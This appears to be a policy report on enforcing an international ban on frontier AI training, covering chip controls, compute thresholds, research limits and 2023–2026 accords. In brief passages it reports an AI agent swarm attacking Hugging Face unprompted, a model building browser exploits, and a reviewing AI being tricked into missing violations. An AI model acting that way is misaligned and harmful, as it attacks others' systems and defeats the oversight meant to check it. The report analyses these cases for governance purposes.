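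The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a location-verification feature on advanced chips before export and oblige exporters to report suspected diversion. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring such a feature. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built location software, but customers can choose whether to install it, and a smuggler presumably would not. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or shutdown features. China would distrust a monitoring feature designed by the United States alone, so under a treaty both governments would need to examine the design and agree on what it reveals.

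### Whether the controls held China back

People who think the controls failed point out that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies kept producing strong models. In December 2026 the leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, a small gap after four years of controls. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that in August 2025 a Huawei executive said Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, though this is partly advertising because Huawei sells those chips.

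The amount of hardware, however, points to a shortage in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2026 Epoch AI put that at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese companies themselves complain about the shortage. In January 2026, leading figures in the country's AI industry played down its chances of overtaking the United States, which eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) connects with the gap in computing power.

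It is harder to establish how much of the gap the controls caused. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, and that its biggest technology companies would spend about $670 billion on data centers in 2026. The European Union had less than 5%, although the United States was not trying to keep chips from the EU's main economies. China's small share could therefore partly reflect American spending.

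But China is unlike Europe in ways that make the controls look more important. Its companies want more chips badly enough to rent them abroad and, apparently, to pay smugglers. Electricity is no obstacle, since by Chhabra's figures China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added. He thinks computing power is the only important resource in which China is well behind. Chhabra works for a competitor of the Chinese laboratories and has an interest in the controls, but the evidence of unmet demand does not depend on him. He says the controls should be judged by where China would be without them, and it would probably have a good deal more total computing power.

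Both readings can be right, because a company can train a strong model without a large stock of chips. DeepSeek needed about 2,000 chips for one good training run, but a company needs far more to run many experiments at once, serve hundreds of millions of users and train the largest models. Chinese laboratories have also saved computing power by training their models to imitate the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. Distillation works only while somebody else is training the stronger model, so it would help a cheater much less under a worldwide ban.

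Whether capping the size of a country's largest sites would help enforce a treaty depends on how large a run the treaty allows. At the speed assumed earlier, Horinger could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in less than nine hours, so capping sites at Horinger's size would do nothing to enforce that draft. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in some other proposals, would take the whole site almost a year.

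### China's own chips

China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy them. A Chinese laboratory that could get all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have had little use for domestic chips, which were worse and had unreliable software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least a few years.

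Chinese chips have advanced furthest in running finished models, which is easier than training them. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as starting to be used for training as well. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, a Chinese company can already train a large model without American chips.

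Quantity is the bigger limit. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory for its chips as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it about 200 times Huawei's output of computing power. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, so the total gap would still be about 100 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

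Less efficient chips also make data centers easier to find, because they use more power. Horinger's computing equipment draws about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with Parshall's 1.28 kilowatts for Nvidia's H100 servers. A secret site with domestic chips would need over 60% more electricity, and more cooling, for the same work. This advantage for inspectors will fade if Chinese chips become more efficient.

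### What carries over to a treaty

A treaty would have a great advantage over the export controls because the country receiving the chips would help enforce it. American officials now have to keep chips out of China without access to the places where they end up. The Chinese government could search its own companies' data centers for chips, arrest smugglers and demand records from electricity suppliers. Other governments would also have more reason to help. At present, Malaysia or Singapore would be policing its own businesses to preserve an American advantage, but under a treaty it would be enforcing a rule that also bound the United States. The amount of smuggling since 2022 is therefore probably a poor guide to how much private companies would get away with if both great powers wanted to stop them.

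Chip export controls are weaker evidence about a government that signs an agreement and then cheats. Businesses seeking profit carried out nearly all the known evasion, and some were careless enough to be named in an indictment. A state could move chips with its own transport and through its own customs service.

Export controls also have an easier goal than a ban would. They succeed if China has much less computing power than the United States, so a leak of 140,000 chips a year is tolerable. That is less than 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents produced so far, but it is enough for 140 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to pass the MIRI limit within a month. A ban could reduce smuggling by 99% and still leave enough chips for one such cluster every year. Registering chips at the factory might do better than that, because it would reveal that chips were missing even when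 nobody knew where they had gone.

The MIRI plan for countries outside the agreement relies on refusing to sell them chips and equipment. China's effort to make its own chips suggests how an excluded state would respond, and the results are fairly encouraging for the plan. China has money, engineers, cheap power and an existing electronics industry, yet after four years its main supplier produces about half a percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Most countries have none of these advantages and would take much longer. But the plan depends on the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan continuing to refuse sales as well, and refusing sales does not stop an outsider from using a few thousand chips it already has.

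The agreement would have to include China, and the controls make that harder to enforce by encouraging China to build its own chip factories. Each new factory adds another place where inspectors must count chips and weakens the threat of cutting off supplies if China breaks the agreement. A treaty signed in 2022 could have relied on that threat more than one signed in 2028.

The reversals in American policy are the most troubling part of the record for supporters of a ban. Within a single year, Washington blocked the H20, allowed it for a fee and then opened the way to a much better chip. China didn't have to hide anything to get this result. A treaty would be harder to change than a Commerce Department rule, because other states would object and a withdrawal would be public. But the pressure to weaken it would be at least as strong, because a ban would cost Nvidia and its customers far more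 than the loss of one market, and each government would have to resist its own companies for years.

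## Measurements of falling compute needs, and the limits on research they would require

A compute threshold in a treaty stays fixed unless the parties change it, while AI developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that DeepSeek used a fifth as much to train V3.2, released in December 2025. V3.2 still scores far higher on Epoch's index of AI capabilities (146 against 126). A ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP in early 2023 would have forbidden GPT-4 but allowed a much better model less than three years later.

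Researchers call the fall in compute needs algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. The faster compute needs fall, the sooner developers can stay under a fixed compute threshold and still train the systems it was meant to prevent.

### Estimates of the rate

The best-known early estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a formula that other researchers had fitted to training runs:

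L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. Larger models and more data reduce the loss. Ho and colleagues let the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a 2020 model counts as larger than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters. They used the growth rate that best fit the data as their estimate of progress. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, they could convert that rate into a reduction in compute. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

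Their estimate covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later training, which has since become much more important.

A simpler method is to pick a test score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through the points. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applied this to recent models and estimated that the compute needed halved every two months. But few models set a record at any one score, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and got similar scores with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year.

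Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, revised his view in February 2026. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, his best guess is that required compute falls tenfold each year across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He admits that his guess might change from one day to the next.

Prices suggest a rate closer to the 2024 estimate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for the algorithmic factor. These figures are for the cost of using models, but the cost of training them could fall faster or slower.

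If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the required compute must fall by a factor of 100, or 6.6 halvings, to come within the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Assumed rate | Fall in required compute per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14.3 months | 1.8× | 7.9 years |
| Halving every 8 months | 2.8× | 4.4 years |
| Halving every 4.5 months | 6.3× | 2.5 years |
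| Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10× | 2 years |
| MIRI's high estimate | 60× | 1.1 years |

If the compute needed kept falling tenfold a year, the same capability would take only 10^22 FLOP after four years. A hidden cluster just under the draft's limit of 16 H100s could do that much computation in about a week. If the compute needed instead halved every eight months, it would take almost nine years to fall to that level.

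Better hardware is a separate problem because it makes each operation cheaper without changing the number needed. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Over 4.4 years that is a factor of six, so the cost of the capability in the example would fall by a factor of 600 rather than 100. A cluster equivalent to 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would then cost about $83,000. Governments could stop hardware improvements more easily than better methods, because only a few factories make advanced chips, while anyone with an idea and enough chips to test it could find a better method.

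### Whether the gains depend on scale

The measured rates may not apply to developers who have to keep their training runs small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the older designs needed. In small runs, the improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older type of language model. The saving grew with the size of the run, reaching a factor of about 3,360 when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

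Two changes account for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. In that case, capabilities would eventually stop improving if compute stopped growing, which would make a ban much more practical.

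However, the evidence for it is fairly weak. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the main result is an extrapolation over several powers of ten. The MIRI draft would also allow runs almost 80 times as large as the 2023 budget in that extrapolation. A violator could therefore use any method that works at that scale, and would miss only those that need larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that researchers under a lasting compute limit might develop methods that make increasingly good use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

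*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress among the most advanced models mainly to more compute, which suggests that a cap would work. But it also finds that better methods have the largest effects below the frontier, where a treaty's limit would be, and that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A threshold that is safe against an average developer may therefore fail against the best one, whose methods could be worth almost two years of progress at Ho's tenfold rate. Inspectors might not know which developers had those methods.

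### Models that nobody can recall

A government can order a company to stop training a model or selling access to it, but it can do little about an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Removing the original file doesn't affect the copies, which work without any contact with the company that made them. Users can also remove the safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

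Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released its weights a month earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026.

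The lag seems to be longer for hacking, one of the more dangerous abilities. Barry put it at six to seven months in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months that summer. All these figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the most advanced systems is probably longer.

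A model months behind the best ones can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, the leading open model for hacking. When developers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, they publish the fix before most users have received it. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

Given this lag, if a closed model turns out to be dangerous, governments may have only three to seven months before someone publishes an equivalent. They could use that time to prohibit the release, since few companies can train such models. After the release, they would have to control everyone who could run the model. That group would soon include owners of ordinary computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

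### Getting more out of a finished model

Developers can improve an existing model by training it further or letting it reason for longer before it answers, so existing models matter more to a ban than they would if their abilities were fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the extra computing used for longer reasoning from the traditional approach of larger training runs.

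By one estimate in Epoch AI's survey, the first reasoning models gained about as much on difficult science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. Other techniques applied after pre-training usually each gave a gain equivalent to 5 to 30 times the training compute. If a tenfold gain applied generally, a model trained with the permitted 10^24 FLOP would perform like an older one trained with 10^25. These gains do not simply multiply, and some may be specific to the tests, but a limit on pre-training does not restrict them.

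Distillation, which Chinese laboratories have used to save compute, could also give a violator a starting model for little compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. But a distilled model does not by itself surpass the model it imitates, so distilling today's open models would not produce superintelligence.

The MIRI draft separately limits further training, which covers part of this problem. It does not limit how long a model may reason, because it is meant to let people keep using existing AI. Barnett replies that if dangerous amounts of reasoning need a lot of computing power, they may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already monitor. This reply is strong for a project that runs thousands of copies of a model at once, but weaker for one that runs a few copies for months. Sixteen standard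 H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold the largest open models, so a cluster that the draft leaves unregistered could run one.

### What limits on research could achieve

Supporters of a ban reply that every measured rate comes from an industry with almost no restrictions. Companies were hiring rapidly, and the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. The comparison between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same weakness, since under a ban from 2023 far fewer people would have worked on the methods that DeepSeek used. The MIRI draft limits research for this reason. Barnett thinks some such limits would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months.

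In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that prohibition might reduce the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would lengthen the 4.4 years in the example to 44, and the two years to 20. But the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas, so a tenth of the researchers may well make more than a tenth of the discoveries. If progress varied with the square root of effort, the same cut would give 14 years and about six. Even these shorter times would be a large gain for a policy meant to provide more time.

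Research is harder to detect than training. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide, while the draft requires a cluster to be registered only once it reaches the equivalent of 16. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a hidden laboratory could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to find out which ones work at scale.

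Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a ban on research, in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training code for new methods, scanning what users ask AI systems to do |
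| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Keeping algorithms, data and AI systems that can do research out of more hands |

For secret projects, he gives priority to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. One model for whistleblowing is an American program that pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared organisations, he prefers automated checks of their code and of what their AI systems are doing.

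Scher also values checking training code for unfamiliar methods. If a secret laboratory discovered a more efficient way to train models and tried to use it on a large declared cluster, the inspectors there would see an unpublished method and could ask where it came from. Such checks would not help if the laboratory had enough hidden chips of its own, and Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem.

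Other weaknesses apply only to particular methods. Scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool. Someone could trick a reviewing AI into missing a violation, and foreign inspectors would need proof that the AI had reviewed all the code. A rule that lets chips run only approved models would resemble the software locks on films and music, which have a poor record. Five of the 28 measures, such as educating researchers about the rules, do not check compliance. Scher remains unsure how easy verification would be.

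The small number of experts makes limits on research easier to enforce. Barnett roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, and he thinks a government would have trouble recruiting the best of them in secret. But states that refuse to open military data centers to inspectors would probably also refuse to open classified research programs.

### When AI does the research

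Limits on human researchers are much less effective if AI can replace the researchers. As one sign of how much AI already helps, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Companies are trying to automate the rest of the work.

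A secret project would then need chips but hardly any scientists. Fewer people could defect or talk to an inspector, and the project could copy its best researcher as often as its hardware allowed. Scher sees one advantage for inspectors in that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could scan the work of AI systems on declared chips, but not on hidden ones.

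Nobody knows how much faster progress would become. Ho thinks shortages of compute would probably prevent an explosive acceleration, but he gives roughly a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a year. That would cut the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^21 FLOP, which the 16-chip cluster could perform in under a day. Another Epoch AI report, from July 2026, argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

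A ban would be much easier to maintain if it began before anyone released a model that could do this research on its own. The MIRI draft is meant to stop development before that point. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research ability. But researchers cannot yet determine the limits of a model's abilities, so a low score would not prove that the model was safe.

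### The cost of watching smaller computers

If the compute required for a capability keeps falling, enforcement has to cover more people. At the speed the MIRI drafters assume, one H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would require only that many in 3.5 years if the requirement fell tenfold each year, or in almost eight years if it halved every eight months. An H100 costs about $31,000, which a small business or a well-paid hobbyist can afford. Barnett thinks that controls based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough.

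*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Punishing people afterwards would be useless, so a government might have to be able to stop almost anyone at any time. Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He does not recommend building it and recognises that a tyrant could abuse it. But if a home computer could produce a superintelligence, similar surveillance might be the only way to enforce a ban.

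In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman also warns that governments frightened of what small groups can do may turn to mass surveillance. He regards that as a disaster in itself, and would consider a containment policy that ended in a police state a failure.

Even milder measures would intrude on ordinary life. Barnett mentions asking internet providers to look for traffic that suggests training spread over many sites. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers and secure workplaces without personal devices. He acknowledges that governments could misuse some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that its proposed agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though it expects the risk to be smaller than if the AI race continued.

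One reply is that a program could examine a company's code and report only whether it contains forbidden research, so inspectors would look at the code only if the program found something. This could work reasonably well for organisations that expect audits. It is less reassuring for private computers, because their owners would have to accept a program they could not switch off and trust the government not to change its purpose.

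Another reply is that the rules can be narrow, as the MIRI draft's are meant to be. Governments could also keep new chips in large data centers and rent out computing time, so that fewer people owned hardware that needed watching. That would keep monitoring out of private homes as long as dangerous training required many chips.

Narrow rules are hard to write because better training data may matter as much as better algorithms, and Scher leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. If the rules exempt too much, methods will keep improving and enforcement will extend to ordinary computers sooner. Strict limits on the research of tens of thousands of specialists could therefore protect everyone else's privacy for longer, but they would place a considerable burden on the specialists.

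## Conduct and opinion: what governments, companies and the public have done since 2023

The leading states have not agreed to stop, though the enforcement objection assumes for the sake of argument that they have. The record since 2023 gives some idea of how close they are to agreeing and how seriously they enforce the smaller promises they have made.

### From a pause to the tools for one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause, which governments should impose if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused, no government imposed a pause, and in July Musk announced his own AI company,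 xAI.

The institute went further in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, but the text is about thirty words long and does not mention enforcement.

The next large appeal came from nearly 1,400 employees of the leading AI companies, who asked for the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). The newsletter amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, dates the statement to 28 July 2026. According to the American think tank IFP, the statement claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious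 risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to address them.

The employees asked for less than the 2023 letter did, because building a tool doesn't commit anyone to using it. But their request addresses the enforcement objection more directly. Harack, Trager and colleagues thought states could verify rules on data center computations after about five years of serious effort. If governments had begun the week the employees published their statement, those five years would end in 2031.

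### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive joined the call for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

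He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

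Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. Scher also lists resident auditors as a way to verify a ban on research, so the experience could be useful for a stricter agreement. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority and can have a bank fined or restricted. Evaluators who are present because of a company's voluntary promise can report a problem, but the company can end the arrangement.

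The second step may be illegal without government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Leicht also points out that the industry has not agreed on how to measure a "paced" project, which could be by the model's abilities, the computing power it uses or the share of staff working on new systems. Inspectors cannot check whether a company is keeping to a limit until that measure is chosen. A treaty with a compute threshold at least avoids this problem.

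### Beijing and Washington

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to hold back China's economy, and thinks the position may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The plan gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without the United States losing its lead, and he wants to keep the export controls on chips. A country that is behind would therefore be agreeing to stay there. In Roussel and colleagues' model, it would want to do so only if it strongly feared catastrophe, and China's public response shows no sign of such fear.

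President Trump was not keen on an agreement either. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he described AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no second place. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but they agreed on no limits. Trump said afterwards that he had not wanted even the channel: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

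An incident channel is still worth having. If an AI system attacked Chinese computers from an American data center, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Under a future treaty, the same channel could help inspectors sort out false alarms. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is an encouraging precedent. The two governments agreed on it in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later. But they had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958 and had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. No comparable talks about limiting AI were under way when Trump and Xi met.

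### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, a few days after the summit, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the five largest owners of AI chips, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should assess them, and a committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed. The accord allows that laws may follow but creates no legal duties.

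Nothing in the accord limits what a company may build, so it doesn't test whether a ban could work. A company could keep every promise in it and still train the largest model in history. The accord does show how this government treats promises about AI from companies it could easily regulate.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. In the cheating inequality, that makes S, the loss from getting caught, close to zero. If S were zero, complying would be the better choice only if cheating were certain to be detected, whatever the gain from cheating. In practice S is somewhat higher, because a company that broke its word could lose customers or prompt Congress to act. Trump's adviser David Sacks argues that existing laws would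 punish negligent companies. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done, which would be too late if a disaster killed everyone.

Another weakness is that each company chooses its own auditor and receives the report. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the audits but wants the auditors to answer to a federal agency. Financial auditors in the United States also work for the companies they examine, but the accord has no equivalent of the public board that has inspected the auditors of listed companies since 2002 and can punish them.

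The accord also had no dates at first. A White House task force took charge of it and adopted a charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and settled a timetable. The companies were to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

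The deadlines are an improvement, because outsiders can easily see whether a company has hired an auditor. But it took two months to agree on dates for six companies that all wanted to please the same government. The United States has courts, regulators and full access to these companies' premises, so the lack of penalties is a choice. Earlier on the day of the signing, Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology.

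OpenAI has shown restraint without any agreement. The day before the signing, it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing sometimes meant not training a model at all. Such decisions can slow a company down, but rivals cannot confirm that a model does not exist, so they have little reason to slow down in return.

### Declarations and deadlines

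Other governments were more open to international rules in the autumn of 2026. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

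On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China.

Here is what these initiatives, and the earlier ones, amounted to in early December 2026:

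| Initiative | Who has committed | To what | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No leading laboratory | A six-month pause in training stronger models | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic | Access for outside evaluators | The evaluators | None stated |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | A way to handle AI incidents | No inspector | None announced |
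| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Auditors the companies hire | None stated |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents | Outside testers | None reported |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal, November 2026 | Nobody yet | A global framework within a year | Independent oversight, still undefined | Undecided |
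| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Nobody yet | Human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks | Undecided | Undecided |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Governments at the Geneva conference | Drafting rules within two years | Undecided | Undecided |

No row after the first contains a limit on the size of training runs or the pace of development, and no row contains a penalty. The texts mostly rely on oversight and transparency, which made no detectable difference to treaties in Poirier and Hoffman's review. Most of these texts are first steps, however.

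The talks on autonomous weapons show how slow the next steps can be. Governments put these weapons on the agenda of a UN arms convention in 2013, but did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so one country can delay an agreement.

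An AI treaty that took 13 years would probably come too late for a compute threshold to do much good. Even at the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need little enough compute to fall within the MIRI draft's limit in about eight years. But governments can move faster, as they did when they signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, only two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer. In that case the danger was visible, there were few producers, and substitutes were on the way. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has no substitute, and governments disagree about the danger.

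### What to ask for

Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development but rejects a ban, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier.

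Only the first of his three reasons concerns whether a halt is feasible rather than desirable. It assumes that authoritarian states would stay out of a halt or cheat, but then they could also cheat on the speed limits that his third step might lead to. Verification does not clearly favour his plan either, because it is easier to check that machines are idle than that they are improving AI at an approved rate. Incentives are a better argument for his plan, since a state has less to gain by cheating on a milder limit.

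ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, and MIRI argue that governments could enforce a ban if their leaders wanted one. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. MIRI's draft agreement sets out the argument in detail. No government has tried to enforce a ban, so events since 2023 have not refuted the claim. But the condition is hard to meet, because American and Chinese leaders would have to want a ban, and their successors would have to keep wanting it through elections, recessions and each new estimate of what the other side was hiding.

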